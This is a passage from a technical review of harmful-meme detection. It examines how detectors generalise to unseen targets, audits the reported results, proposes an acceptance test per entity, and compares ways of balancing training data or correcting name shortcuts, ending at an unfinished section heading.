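GRU and VGG largely fail on unfamiliar targets. GRU's recall falls from 0.74 to 0.19 for entities never labelled harmful in training, and the 95% intervals (0.69–0.78 and 0.09–0.37) do not overlap. In the two unfamiliar sets, both detectors flag a larger share of harmless pairs than of harmful ones. Chance could explain that reversal in such small samples, but neither detector shows any sign of recognising attacks on new targets.

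ViLBERT CC, a vision-language model first trained on captioned web images, has a much higher recall, 0.72, because it flags most pairs as harmful. It flags about 66% of all pairs whose entities were never harmful in training and 74% of those with unseen entities. Among pairs with unseen entities, it flags harmless ones slightly more often than harmful ones.

DISARM is the only detector in the table that combines recall near 0.7 with a false positive rate below 0.25 on unfamiliar entities, and the results for its parts suggest why. The version given only the entity and background text has a recall of 0.06 on unseen entities and 0.07 on those never harmful in training. It also flags only 5–7% of the harmless pairs in these two sets, so it predicts "harmless" almost every time. A learned table of names can't hold label information about a name absent from training. The part that uses BERT to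 process the caption and name still has a recall of 0.56 on unseen entities, with a false positive rate of 0.32. BERT can use the caption's wording, which may be hostile whoever the target is.

### What the three sets can and cannot show

DISARM's reported figures on seen entities are inconsistent. Accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless pairs correctly left unflagged, weighted by the number of harmful and harmless pairs. Recall of 0.86 and a correctly unflagged share of 0.81 give an accuracy of 0.84, but Sharma and colleagues report 0.78. If the accuracy and false positive rate are right, DISARM's recall on seen entities was about 0.75, not 0.86. The fall to 0.70 on unseen entities would then be about 0.05 instead of 0.16. The figures for GRU, VGG and ViLBERT are consistent with their reported accuracies.

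Sharma and colleagues compare detectors mainly by macro-F1, on which DISARM scores 0.78 on the seen set, 0.65 on the set never harmful in training and 0.64 on the unseen set. This fall exaggerates how much worse DISARM does on new entities, because the share of harmful pairs also drops, from 52% to 22% and 17%. A detector with a recall of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.20 on all three sets would have macro-F1 scores of 0.77, 0.73 and 0.71. The changing share of harmful pairs could therefore account for nearly half of DISARM's fall between seen and unseen entities. It doesn't affect recall or the false positive rate in this way, because recall is calculated only from harmful pairs and the false positive rate only from harmless ones.

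The small sets still limit the conclusions we can draw from recall. DISARM's recall of 0.70 is based on 16 harmful pairs, so its confidence interval is roughly 0.44 to 0.86, which overlaps with GRU's interval of 0.14 to 0.56 on the same pairs. The evidence for DISARM is stronger on the 27 pairs whose entities were never harmful in training, where its interval is about 0.50 to 0.83 and doesn't overlap with GRU's, which is 0.09 to 0.37.

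Sharma and colleagues suggest that training biased the detectors about entities that were always harmless in the training data, since results were better for entities that never appeared there. The results for GRU and VGG fit this explanation, but each found only four or five harmful pairs in either set, too few to establish a difference. DISARM's recall is nearly the same in both sets. ViT, another image-only detector, shows the opposite pattern, with a recall of 0.56 for entities that were always harmless in training and 0.19 for unseen ones.

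Rarely mentioned entities probably appear in different kinds of memes from those featuring Biden and Trump, and the attacks on them may be harder to recognise. Comparing seen with unseen entities can't separate these effects from the effect of familiarity, because the test memes change too.

### Holding one target out

A stronger unseen-target test keeps the test memes fixed and changes the training data. The tester chooses a politician, sets aside test memes about that person and trains the detector three times:

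1. On all the training memes.
2. On the training memes that neither name nor show the politician.
3. On all the training memes except a random selection with the same number of harmful and harmless memes as were removed in the second run.

The third version shows how much the detector's performance drops from having less training data alone. Any further difference between the second and third versions comes from memes about the politician.

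The changes in recall and the false positive rate help show what the detector had learned from memes about the politician. Suppose most of those memes were harmful, and removing all of them from training lowers recall from 0.90 to 0.70 and the false positive rate from 0.50 to 0.20. Both rates fell, so the detector had been raising the score of every meme about the politician, as a name shortcut would. If recall fell but the false positive rate stayed the same or rose, the detector would have become worse at telling attacks from jokes, which suggests that it had lost useful information. Removing only the harmful memes about the politician tests for the opposite shortcut, in which the detector misses attacks on someone who appeared only in harmless training memes.

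*FigMemes* (Liu, Geigle and colleagues, 2022) used a similar design for topics and drawing styles. Its 5,141 memes came from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, and the task was to recognise devices such as irony and metaphor. The researchers automatically grouped the memes' texts by topic, trained detectors on one group, and tested them on held-out memes from that group and on memes from another. They also trained on photographic memes and tested on drawn ones, and vice versa. With such splits, the same entities can appear in both training and test data unless the tester checks for overlap, because the same president can appear in memes about immigration, vaccines and elections.

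Removing a politician from the training memes also doesn't remove what a pre-trained model has learned from the web. The data used to pre-train BERT and CLIP probably included most well-known politicians before DISARM's training began. Invented people, and people who became prominent after a model's pre-training, are closer to being unseen targets.

### Transfer between Harm-C and Harm-P

Many papers test generalisation by training on one dataset and testing on another. Pramanick and colleagues did this in both directions with their COVID-19 and US politics datasets in the paper that introduced MOMENTA. The scores are macro-F1 for classifying memes as harmful or harmless.

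| Detector | Harm-P, trained on Harm-P | Harm-P, trained on Harm-C | Harm-C, trained on Harm-C | Harm-C, trained on Harm-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 86.0 | 74.2 | 78.1 | 71.3 |
| VisualBERT | 86.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 72.6 |
| MOMENTA | 88.3 | 80.3 | 82.8 | 76.3 |

VisualBERT scores 11.5 points lower on Harm-P when trained on Harm-C than when trained on Harm-P itself. This drop doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar targets, because the topic also changes, from the pandemic to elections and debates, and so does the share of harmful memes.

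Many targets appear in both HarMeme and Harm-P. The example searches for Harm-P include HarMeme's search for memes about Trump not wearing a mask, and the HarMeme paper also lists "US Election and COVID Memes" as a search term. A detector that learned from one dataset to treat Trump as a sign of harm could use the same shortcut on the other. That would raise the transfer score, so good transfer between these datasets doesn't rule out the shortcut.

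The 11.5-point loss is doubtful because the original Harm-P contains duplicates, which favoured detectors trained on Harm-P over those trained on Harm-C. When *Unpacking Hateful Memes* removed the duplicates, only 1,715 of the 3,552 memes remained. Pramanick and colleagues now mark the original Harm-P as obsolete in their code repository.

Breiteneder and colleagues retrained VisualBERT and MOMENTA to distinguish harmless, partially harmful and very harmful memes, using the corrected Harm-P. VisualBERT's F1 score was 35.6, compared with 63.7 in 2021, and MOMENTA's was 39.0, compared with 66.7. On Harm-C, which did not need the correction, the models' scores were only 3 to 5 points below those of 2021, so differences in training probably explain little of the 28-point fall on Harm-P. The 86.1 for VisualBERT is not a sound baseline for measuring a loss.

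When trained on both datasets together, VisualBERT scores 74.9 on Harm-C and 76.9 on Harm-P, but 80.5 on the two test sets combined. A combined score that far above both separate scores is also hard to reconcile with a single model tested on the same memes.

*HateSieve* (2024) reports a larger loss when the datasets have less in common. After training on Harm-C, its detector had an F1 score of 83.1 on Harm-C, 78.5 on Harm-P and 63.8 on Hateful Memes. *HateSieve* attributes the difference to subject matter, since Hateful Memes covers racist, sexist, homophobic and religious hate. That explanation is plausible, but the entities and the definition of the positive label also differ. None of these comparisons can show how much of the loss comes from new targets.

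### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent robustness tests still mostly vary the dataset, time period or input quality instead of holding out a target. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* includes an evaluation across attack targets, but its main results are for whole datasets.

*SyRHM* looks up similar memes in a database before it classifies a new one. Its cross-dataset test kept the Harm-C test memes and changed the source of the database. Accuracy was 70.3% with memes from either Harm-C or Harm-P, 68.9% with Hateful Memes and 75.1% with MultiOFF. The paper suggests that MultiOFF and Harm-P helped because they overlap with Harm-C in political and COVID-related content. MultiOFF's memes date from 2016, so they can overlap in politics and politicians but not in the pandemic. The test is good evidence that the method doesn't need a database from the same collection, but it doesn't measure performance on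 unseen targets, because the politicians in the test memes stay the same and the underlying model may already have learned about them.

Newer datasets allow some target-by-target measurements. The target labels in Meme3W, from Li and colleagues, let a tester calculate how often a detector misses attacks on each target. The tester can't calculate the false positive rate for each target, because the harmless memes have no entity labels. This gap matters most for politicians and groups that are attacked often, because a detector that relies on names would wrongly flag harmless memes about them.

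### An acceptance test

An operator needs a rule for deciding whether a detector is ready for use. The limits proposed here are a starting point based on sample sizes and the plausible consequences of errors, not an established standard. The operator should set the limits and the list of entities before running the detector.

The list should include:

- the ten entities most strongly associated with harm in the training data and the ten most strongly associated with harmlessness;
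- the entities that appear most often on the platform, whatever their skew;
- the groups that the platform's definition of harm protects;
- comparable politicians from opposing parties, even if only one of them is skewed;
- at least 20 entities absent from training, pooled into one result.

For each listed entity, the tester calculates how much both error rates differ from those on memes about other entities, with a 95% interval for each difference. The detector passes only if each interval lies entirely between −10 and +10 percentage points. A small sample gives a wide interval, so a detector can't pass just because the test had too few memes to reveal a problem. The next table shows the effect of this rule when the error rate is about 20% and the comparison uses 1,000 memes about other entities.

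| Memes about the entity, per label | Margin of error for the gap | Largest observed gap that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | ±20 points | None |
| 50 | ±11 points | None |
| 100 | ±8 points | 2 points |
| 200 | ±6 points | 4 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | 5 points |

With 50 memes, even a detector with no observed gap would fail. A sensible minimum is therefore 100 harmless and 100 harmful memes for each entity, and 200 of each is better. The minimum for 20 entities is about 4,000 memes, more than HarMeme contains, although a meme that mentions two listed entities counts for both. If a target is too rare, the tester can pool it with similar ones, but the operator then has no evidence about that target alone.

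The pooled unseen entities need at least 200 memes per label and must meet the same limit. Their interval should come from repeatedly resampling whole entities, because results on 100 memes about one new politician are weak evidence of how the detector will do on the next. Since a detector must pass for every entity, testing more of them doesn't make it easier for a bad detector to pass, but it does raise the chance that a sound one fails for one entity through bad luck. If that happens, the tester should collect a fresh sample for that entity.

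A limit in percentage points is too loose when errors are rare. If a detector flags 2% of harmless memes in general but 8% of those about A, the gap is only 6 points, but harmless memes about A are four times as likely to be flagged. For automatic removal, the false positive rate for any entity should therefore also be no more than double the background rate. If moderators review memes in order of score, the BPSN and BNSP AUCs matter more than the gap at one threshold. In either case, the detector should not be used if its subgroup AUC for an entity is more than 0.10 below its AUC for other memes, because it is then much worse at telling attacks on that entity from harmless mentions.

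The test has to use the same text extraction as the deployed system. Breiteneder and colleagues tried three OCR programs on the Harm-C and Harm-P test memes, and even the best had a word error rate of 52%. With text from that program, MOMENTA's three-class F1 score on Harm-C fell from 52.1 to 40.8. A detector that passes with clean captions can fail when OCR misreads the names and insults.

Under the 10-point limit, GRU fails on the entities never harmful in training, since its recall is between 36 and 66 points lower than on seen entities. DISARM would not pass on unseen entities either, because its gap is too uncertain. Its published recalls, taken at face value, give a gap of 16 points, but the interval runs from about 0 to about 40, which includes values on both sides of the limit. It would take more harmful memes about unseen targets to tell whether DISARM is good enough.

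## Balancing the data

Balancing changes the training data so that an entity's name no longer predicts the label. A team can delete examples, collect more, give some examples extra weight, or add matched counterexamples that keep the entity but change the label. The team applies each method one entity at a time, because a dataset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless memes can still be badly skewed for one person or group.

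MAMI, a dataset with 10,000 training memes labelled for misogyny, is balanced by label but not by how often women appear. Half of its memes are misogynistic, according to *MemeWeaver* (2026), but *UPB at SemEval-2022 Task 5* (2022) reports that object-detection software found a woman 2,262 times in the misogynistic memes and only 639 times in the others. The paper's detector flagged close-ups of famous women as misogynistic even when a neutral or positive word replaced the text.

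### The counts for three politicians

The published counts for Ext-Harm-P show how much the dataset would have to change to be balanced. For each politician, the last column gives the number of harmful pairs to delete, or harmless pairs to add, so that half of the pairs are harmful.

| Entity | Harmful pairs | Harmless pairs | Pairs to delete or add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 333 | 47 | 286 |
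| Donald Trump | 285 | 106 | 179 |
| Barack Obama | 142 | 94 | 48 |
| Total | 760 | 247 | 513 |

A name stops predicting the label only when its harmful share matches that of the other entities. Across Ext-Harm-P, 36% of pairs are harmful, so a politician's name with a 50% harmful share would still weakly predict harm. Bringing Biden down to 36% would take 549 new harmless pairs, compared with 286 to reach 50%.

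### Deleting examples

Deleting harmful pairs needs no new labels and makes training faster. For Obama the loss is fairly small, at 48 of 142 harmful pairs, but for Biden it is 286 of 333, or 86%. Some of the wording in the deleted pairs would have helped the detector recognise attacks on other people. If an entity has no harmless pairs, deletion removes it from the dataset.

A team can limit the damage by deleting near-duplicates and repeated templates first. It can also combine deleting with adding. Deleting 143 of Biden's harmful pairs and adding 143 harmless ones would give 190 of each and keep the total at 380. In a dataset with one label per meme, deleting a meme about Biden also deletes an example of every other entity in it, so the team has to recount those entities afterwards.

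### Collecting more

New harmless memes add variety, but annotators have to find them. If 30% of new memes about Biden are harmless, annotators must label about 950 to find 286 harmless ones. They must exclude the other roughly 670, because adding everything they labelled would leave Biden's pairs 75% harmful.

Harmless pairs are easier to get for Ext-Harm-P. Sharma and colleagues drew its training pairs only from harmful memes, so any harmless Harm-P meme that mentions Biden could supply a real harmless pair once the team removed duplicates.

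The source of the new memes matters because it can become a shortcut too. In *Misogynous Memes Recognition*, Balducci, Rizzi and Fersini list the words most strongly associated with each label in MAMI, including "zipmeme" and other traces of the websites that the memes came from. *UPB at SemEval-2022 Task 5* reports that deleting website names from the text lowered its detectors' scores, as one would expect if those names helped to predict the label. If all 286 harmless memes about Biden came from one humour site, a detector could learn the site's watermark instead of his name. It is safer to collect the new memes from the same pages and months as the harmful ones, much as Pramanick and colleagues used the same search terms for both labels in Harm-P.

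Adding more memes can't correct biased labelling. *Read as You See* describes a strong tendency in HarMeme to label a meme as harmful if it might damage Trump's public image. If annotators apply a stricter standard to jokes about Trump, the detector will learn that standard even if a team brings the share of Trump memes labelled harmful to 50%. Correcting it means relabelling the memes, preferably with annotators of different political views.

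Most of the evidence that this method works comes from text. Dixon and colleagues reduced false alarms over identity terms by adding harmless passages that contained them. Borkan and colleagues later compared two versions of a public toxicity model, the newer of which used those techniques. On 77,000 template sentences covering 50 identity terms, the newer version was less likely to treat words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as toxic, but some of the bias remained. The versions may also have differed in other ways. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) describes a 2019 study that sampled a second dataset to keep both the classes and the gender terms balanced.

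### Reweighting

Reweighting keeps every example but changes how much each one counts in the loss. The weight for an entity and a label is

w = P(entity) × P(label) / P(entity, label)

The numerator is the share of the data that would have both the entity and the label if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the share that actually has both. Combinations that are too common get a weight below 1, and those that are too rare get a weight above 1.

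Of the 1,007 pairs about the three politicians, 380 are about Biden, 247 are harmless and 47 are both. The weight for the harmless Biden pairs is therefore (380 × 247) / (1,007 × 47), or 1.98. The next table gives all six weights and the totals after weighting.

| Entity | Harmful weight | Harmless weight | Weighted harmful total | Weighted harmless total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.86 | 1.98 | 287 | 93 |
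| Donald Trump | 1.04 | 0.90 | 295 | 96 |
| Barack Obama | 1.25 | 0.62 | 178 | 58 |

All three politicians now have a harmful share of 75%, the average for the group. Trump's harmful pairs gain a little weight because his original share, 73%, was slightly below that average.

These weights stop the detector from using differences in harmful share between the three politicians, but all three names still predict harm because the share across the whole dataset is only 36%. The team has to calculate the weights over all 4,446 pairs to remove that association too. The weights for harmful and harmless pairs then become 0.41 and 5.19 for Biden, 0.49 and 2.37 for Trump, and 0.60 and 1.61 for Obama.

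A weight of 5.19 has roughly the same effect as showing the detector five copies of each harmless pair about Biden. It adds no new jokes, photographs or wording to the 47 examples. If ten of them use one template, the detector can learn the template instead of what makes a joke harmless. One wrongly labelled pair also does about as much damage as five unweighted ones. A large network may memorise all 47, after which their loss is close to zero and multiplying it by five hardly changes the training.

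The formula suits Ext-Harm-P because each pair has one entity. A meme with a single label may mention several entities but can have only one weight. In that case, the team can adjust the weights for one entity at a time and repeat until every entity's share is close to the target.

### Benign confounders in the Hateful Memes Challenge

Variety is most useful when it comes from matched counterexamples, which closely resemble the examples that would otherwise teach a detector the shortcut. The best-known ones in meme research are the benign confounders of the Hateful Memes Challenge.

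Kiela and colleagues began with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. After filtering, annotators rebuilt suitable memes by placing the original text over a stock photograph that preserved the meaning. Other annotators rated how hateful the results were. For each hateful meme, the team looked for a minimal change to the picture or the caption that would make the meme harmless. In the skunk meme from the introduction, they could replace the skunk with roses, or keep the skunk and change the caption to a plain statement about how skunks smell.

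The finished dataset has 10,000 memes, and annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each. At that rate, 286 counterexamples for Biden would take about 129 hours.

In the validation and test sets, 40% of the memes are hateful and have confounders of both kinds. Another 10% are hateful because of the caption or the picture alone. Confounders that keep the caption make up 20%, confounders that keep the picture another 20%, and unrelated harmless memes the last 10%. (Kiela and colleagues call a confounder with a new picture an image confounder, whereas *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) uses that term for one with the same picture.)

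A detector that sees only the caption has to give the same answer for a hateful meme and for the confounder with the same caption, so it gets one of them wrong. If every such confounder is in the same test set as its original, no caption-only detector can score above 80%. The same limit applies to detectors that see only the picture.

The detectors of 2020 scored far below this limit. The caption-only detector was 62.8% accurate and the better of two picture-only detectors was 52.7% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. The best detector that used both caption and picture reached 69.5%, and people reached 84.7%. Kiela and colleagues did not train the same detectors without the confounders, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the difficulty the confounders caused.

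### What the confounders left unbalanced

Kiela and colleagues hoped that confounders would stop detectors from associating words such as "black" and "white" with hate. The published word frequencies suggest they only partly succeeded. Both words are among the ten most common in the hateful memes and in the confounders that keep the caption, but not in the confounders that keep the picture, because the new captions often drop the word. If the frequencies are per meme, "black" is still 1.5 to 3.5 times as common in the hateful half of the validation and test memes as in the harmless half.

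The gap is probably wider for names in captions that are hateful by themselves. No new picture can make such a meme harmless, so it has no harmless version with the same caption. "Muslims" is among the ten most common words in memes that are hateful through the caption or picture alone, but not in any other type of meme.

"Trump" is among the ten most common words only in the unrelated harmless memes. This fits the dataset's definition of hate, which excludes ordinary attacks on famous people, but a detector trained on the dataset could learn to treat memes about Trump as safe. Such a detector would be a poor starting point for one meant to find harmful memes about politicians.

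The confounders may also have added a new cue. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) observes that most hateful memes were made harmless with a caption that just described the picture. A detector could learn that descriptive captions are harmless and still flag every joke about a group. The competition organisers later added confounders that VisualBERT misclassified, including 140 in an extra validation set. This made the test harder for VisualBERT, but the organisers chose these memes based on the model's errors, not by entity.

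A useful counterexample for Biden would keep his name and face but replace the attack with a harmless joke. The team would also need to write or find attacks on politicians who appear mostly in harmless memes.

### Generating neutral versions

Singh and colleagues used AI models to make 2,479 neutral versions of hateful memes from the same dataset. The process had four steps:

1. A vision-language model described the picture without its text.
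2. A language model judged the caption and the description separately. Only memes with a hateful caption and a harmless picture went on to the next step.
3. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the caption to be neutral or positive, with an instruction to keep any mention of the targeted group or person.
4. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew a new meme from the description and the new caption.

These memes suit entity balancing better than the original confounders, because the instruction is meant to keep the entity while changing the message. But the new captions have a limited range. They include respectful statements about Muslims labelled harmless, but few harmless jokes about Muslims, and false alarms are most likely on jokes.

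Singh and colleagues trained ten models with and without the new memes. Weighted F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores weighted by class size, rose for nine of the ten, by 0.3 to 5.4 points. Accuracy changed by −1.8 to +2.0 points. The best model, Qwen2-VL, went from 69.6 to 71.3 in weighted F1 and from 70.8% to 71.9% in accuracy. The error margins for F1 overlapped for every model except RoBERTa. Small changes in accuracy alongside larger gains in F1 suggest that some models mainly shifted their errors from one class to the other.

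The two training sets also differed in more than the added neutral memes. The set grew from about 9,560 to 11,060 memes, and Singh and colleagues used equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful memes in both versions. The larger set must therefore contain about 750 more hateful memes, all of them originals, because the process generated no hateful ones. A fairer control would add the same number of ordinary harmless memes, as Dixon and colleagues did with random Wikipedia passages. The results also don't include false positive rates for each group, so they can't show whether the models relied less on words such as "Muslim".

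People checked 200 of the pairs and generally rated the new memes highly, but seven had no caption. In another pair, the original showed a person with a disability and the new picture did not, so the new meme had lost the entity as well as the hate.

### One picture with three captions

In MHS-Con, the second dataset from Nandi and colleagues, each picture has an explicitly hateful, an implicitly hateful and a benign caption. The team took about 70 memes of each kind from its main dataset, paraphrased their text with a language model, and combined the results with pictures from the web. Of the 1,238 memes, 409 are explicitly hateful, 420 implicitly hateful and 409 benign. A detector that looks only at the picture can therefore get at most about a third of them right.

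Nandi and colleagues designed MHS-Con as a stress test, not as training data, so it provides no evidence that training on such memes reduces a detector's reliance on names. The captions also don't have to name the same group. In their published example, the benign caption mentions a tragedy and names nobody.

None of the three sets replaces one entity with another, as the next table shows.

| Set | What stays | What changes | Entity |
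|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes confounders | Caption or picture | Picture or caption | May stay or disappear |
| 2,479 neutral memes | Mention of the group or person | Message, with the picture redrawn | Meant to stay |
| MHS-Con | Picture | Caption | Stays in the picture, may change in the text |

### When the added images look different

Generated memes can carry traces of the software that made them. Suppose a team adds 286 generated harmless memes about Biden to the 333 harmful and 47 harmless real pairs. The harmful and harmless counts are now equal, but 88% of the real examples are still harmful, and all the generated ones are harmless. A detector that can tell generated images from real ones can keep its old rule for real memes and learn that generated ones are safe. It could then miss an attack on Biden made with an image generator.

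Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that adding generated images can't fully remove this kind of skew if real and generated images differ statistically. The combination of attribute and image source still predicts the label, no matter how many generated images are added. They instead train the model in two stages, first on a balanced set of generated images and then on the real ones, without mixing the two. On datasets of faces and animals, this improved accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by up to 20% over earlier methods. Training on the skewed real images can bring the shortcut back, so they also combine the second stage with other corrections.

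The method is awkward to apply to memes because its first stage also needs generated harmful examples, and Singh and colleagues deliberately avoided generating new hateful content. One compromise is to have the image generator redraw existing harmful memes with their original captions, so nobody has to write new attacks. If it redraws all the existing memes about Biden, the look of the images no longer distinguishes harmful memes from harmless ones. But the detector would then learn about Biden entirely from generated images and might do worse on real ones.

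### Skew in combinations

Even perfectly balanced names can leave a shortcut in combinations of features. Suppose a dataset has 50 memes for each combination in this table.

| | Joke about masks | Joke about golf |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | Harmful | Harmless |
| Politician B | Harmless | Harmful |

A dataset about two politicians and two subjects can be balanced so that exactly half the memes about each politician, and half the memes about each subject, are harmful. But if all the memes that pair a given politician with a given subject have the same label, a detector can get every training meme right by memorising the labels of the four pairs. It can then flag a harmless joke about politician A and masks because the training memes with that pair were harmful.

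*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) makes this argument for text. Its example has four training phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once under each label, but a model can still memorise the word pairs without learning what "not" does, and then misjudge "not very good".

A team could also balance pairs of features, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 246 potential targets that Sharma and colleagues mention form 30,135 possible pairs, while Ext-Harm-P has only 4,446 examples. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that complete balance would be useless even if it were achievable, because a model can learn nothing from a dataset in which every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, is equally common under each label.

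Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some associations are worth keeping, such as the knowledge that Biden was president in 2022, because readers rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out. A meme detector needs such facts. Balancing the labels for Biden removes only the assumption that a meme about him is probably harmful, which doesn't contradict those facts. They also suggest that a model should be able to abstain when the context is too thin to judge. For a platform, this could mean sending the meme to a moderator.

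Their case is therefore much stronger against balancing every feature than against balancing a list of politicians. They acknowledge in a footnote that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. The practical lesson for detector builders is to repeat the audit's count of common combinations after balancing the names, and to test the detector on memes that break those combinations.

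### How well simple balancing works elsewhere

Incomplete balancing can still help considerably. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares simple and complex methods on four datasets in which an irrelevant attribute helps predict the label. In CelebA, the label is whether a person has blond hair, which is more common among the women in the dataset. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land. In MultiNLI, the label is whether one sentence contradicts another, and contradictions are more common when words such as "never" appear. In CivilComments, the closest of the four to memes, the label is whether a comment is toxic. Of the comments that mention an identity group, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest.

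Each combination of label and attribute forms a group. The table shows each method's accuracy (%) on the group where it does worst. Group DRO is a more complex method that changes the loss to focus on the groups with the most errors.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Deletion to equal classes | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
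| Deletion to equal groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Reweighting to equal groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Balancing the groups raised accuracy on the worst-performing group in CivilComments by more than 10 points, and it matched group DRO within the margin of error on every dataset except MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing did less well on MultiNLI because negation words appear in only a small part of the data, so removing a mild shortcut didn't make up for the lost examples. Balancing only the classes did worse than ordinary training on three of the four datasets, probably because random deletion removed many of the few examples that contradicted the shortcut.

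Deleting examples until every group was as small as the smallest left 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and about 19% of the comments in CivilComments. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a theoretical explanation of why this can help for one type of linear classifier, whose decision boundary depends on the most extreme examples. Larger groups tend to contain more extreme values, so unequal group sizes can pull the boundary towards the shortcut.

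Reweighting worked almost as well, but it depended on stopping training early or strongly penalising large values in the model's weights. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models without these safeguards, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 1.5 for deletion. This fits the concern about memorising Biden's 47 harmless pairs. Both methods also needed group labels in the validation set. When the researchers chose models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 17 points for reweighting and 10 for deletion. A team that balances its training data by entity should therefore label the entities in its validation memes too, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on the entity it classifies least accurately.

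These experiments are only partly comparable to meme datasets, because each had one attribute with two values, whereas a meme dataset has dozens of names. Applying the same deletion rule to the three politicians would leave 282 of 1,007 pairs, with 47 in each of six groups. The smallest Waterbirds group was nearly as small, with 56 images, but a pre-trained image model probably needs fewer examples to recognise a bird than to understand a political joke. Idrissi and colleagues also suggest that their benchmarks may be too easy.

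On this evidence, deletion is a reasonable first choice for the Obama memes, since it would leave 94 pairs under each label. For Trump, a team could delete some harmful pairs and reweight the rest. The Biden set needs new harmless examples, because deletion would leave too few harmful pairs and reweighting would rely on the same 47 harmless pairs.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have balanced a meme dataset by named entity and measured how the detector's errors changed. Balducci and colleagues write that adding harmless examples is the most common remedy for bias involving identity terms, but that it was developed for a single type of data, such as text alone. For memes, they instead hide suspicious elements during training or correct the predictions afterwards. They test their detectors on a set that includes both misogynistic and harmless memes for each suspicious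 element, but these elements are words such as "dishwasher" and objects such as earrings, not named people.

The corrected Harm-P would suit the missing experiment. Annotators would first label the entities in the harmful and harmless memes. This seems feasible, since Li and colleagues report that annotators' agreement on the target's name was 0.81 before they resolved disagreements. The team would then train one detector on the original data, one on that data plus harmless memes about the most attacked politicians, and one on the original data plus the same number of harmless memes about other subjects. If false alarms about those politicians fell only in the second detector, without a rise in missed attacks, the improvement would come from balancing the names and not from the extra data.

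## Correcting the training or the prediction

A team that can't find enough harmless memes about a heavily attacked politician can change how the detector learns from the existing memes, or adjust its scores afterwards. Both cost less than labelling new memes, but neither gives the detector new examples. Most published tests of these corrections on memes concern words such as "dishwasher" and objects such as brooms, though a study of Hindi political memes is more relevant to politicians' names.

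### Masking names and faces

Masking hides who is in the meme. The team finds the entities the way it would in a dataset audit, covers the faces, and replaces each name with a neutral word such as "politician", including in the OCR text and any descriptive tags. If a meme mentions two people, the team numbers the labels ("politician 1" and "politician 2") so that it stays clear who insults whom. It then trains the detector on the masked memes, and the operator masks each new meme the same way before scoring it.

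The method depends on the extraction software. If the software misses a tenth of Joe Biden's appearances in Ext-Harm-P, about 33 harmful pairs and 5 harmless ones keep his name, with the same skew as before. Nicknames, job titles and a White House backdrop can also identify him. To check for these clues, the team can train a separate classifier to guess the hidden entity from the masked memes. If the classifier often succeeds, the detector could still learn the same shortcut.

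### Training for the worst-performing group

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, keeps the names but changes which errors matter most in training. It works in four steps:

1. The team divides the training data into groups by entity and label, such as harmless memes about Biden.
2. Every group starts with the same weight, q.
3. After each batch, the algorithm multiplies a group's weight by exp(ηL), where L is the group's average loss and η sets the speed of adjustment. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
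4. It updates the detector to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.

Suppose the loss is 0.2 on harmful memes about politician A and 1.6 on harmless ones. With η = 0.5, the harmless group's share of the weight rises from 50% to 67% after one step, and to 80% after a second if the losses stay the same. Group DRO moves weight towards whichever group the detector currently gets wrong, instead of setting the weights from the counts as ordinary reweighting does.

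In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, group DRO clearly beat simple reweighting on only one of the four datasets, which had only a few groups each. With two labels per target, the 246 potential targets that Sharma and colleagues mention would form 492 groups, or about nine pairs per group in Ext-Harm-P. A team would have to give the few most skewed entities their own groups and pool the rest.

The method also gives more weight to wrongly labelled memes, because their loss tends to stay high. Like reweighting, it needs early stopping or another limit on memorisation, because it stops giving extra weight to a group that the network has memorised.

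### Subtracting what the name predicts

Another approach confines the name shortcut to one part of the model, which the operator later removes. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) developed it for fake-news detection in *Generalizing to the Future*. In their data, 97% of the news items from 2010 to 2017 that mentioned Donald Trump were real, but only 33% of those from 2018 were. A detector that had learned to label items about Trump as real would therefore fail on the 2018 items.

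Zhu and colleagues' model has one branch that receives the full content and another that receives only the entities. During training, the model combines the two outputs, so the entity branch can account for the part of the label that the names predict. At prediction time, the model uses only the content branch. They report that this improved existing detectors on English and Chinese news.

A simplified version for memes adds the two outputs as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If 80% of the memes about politician A are harmful, the entity branch can learn a value of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, for A. Suppose the two branches together give a harmless joke about A log-odds of 1.0, which is a 73% probability of harm. Subtracting the entity branch's 1.39 lowers the log-odds to −0.39 and the probability to 40%.

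The content branch also receives the name and the face as input, so it may also learn the association between the entity and the label. If it learns half of that association, half remains after the subtraction. The entity branch also needs the identities of the people pictured as input, or the content branch will have to learn the association between their faces and the label.

A team that can't retrain its detector could train an entity-only classifier and subtract its output from the detector's score. But this overcorrects if the detector never relied on the name. An attack on A that the detector correctly scored at 73% would fall to 40% and be missed. The team should therefore use a name-swap test to measure how much the name changes the detector's score, and subtract no more than that.

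### Averaging over swapped names

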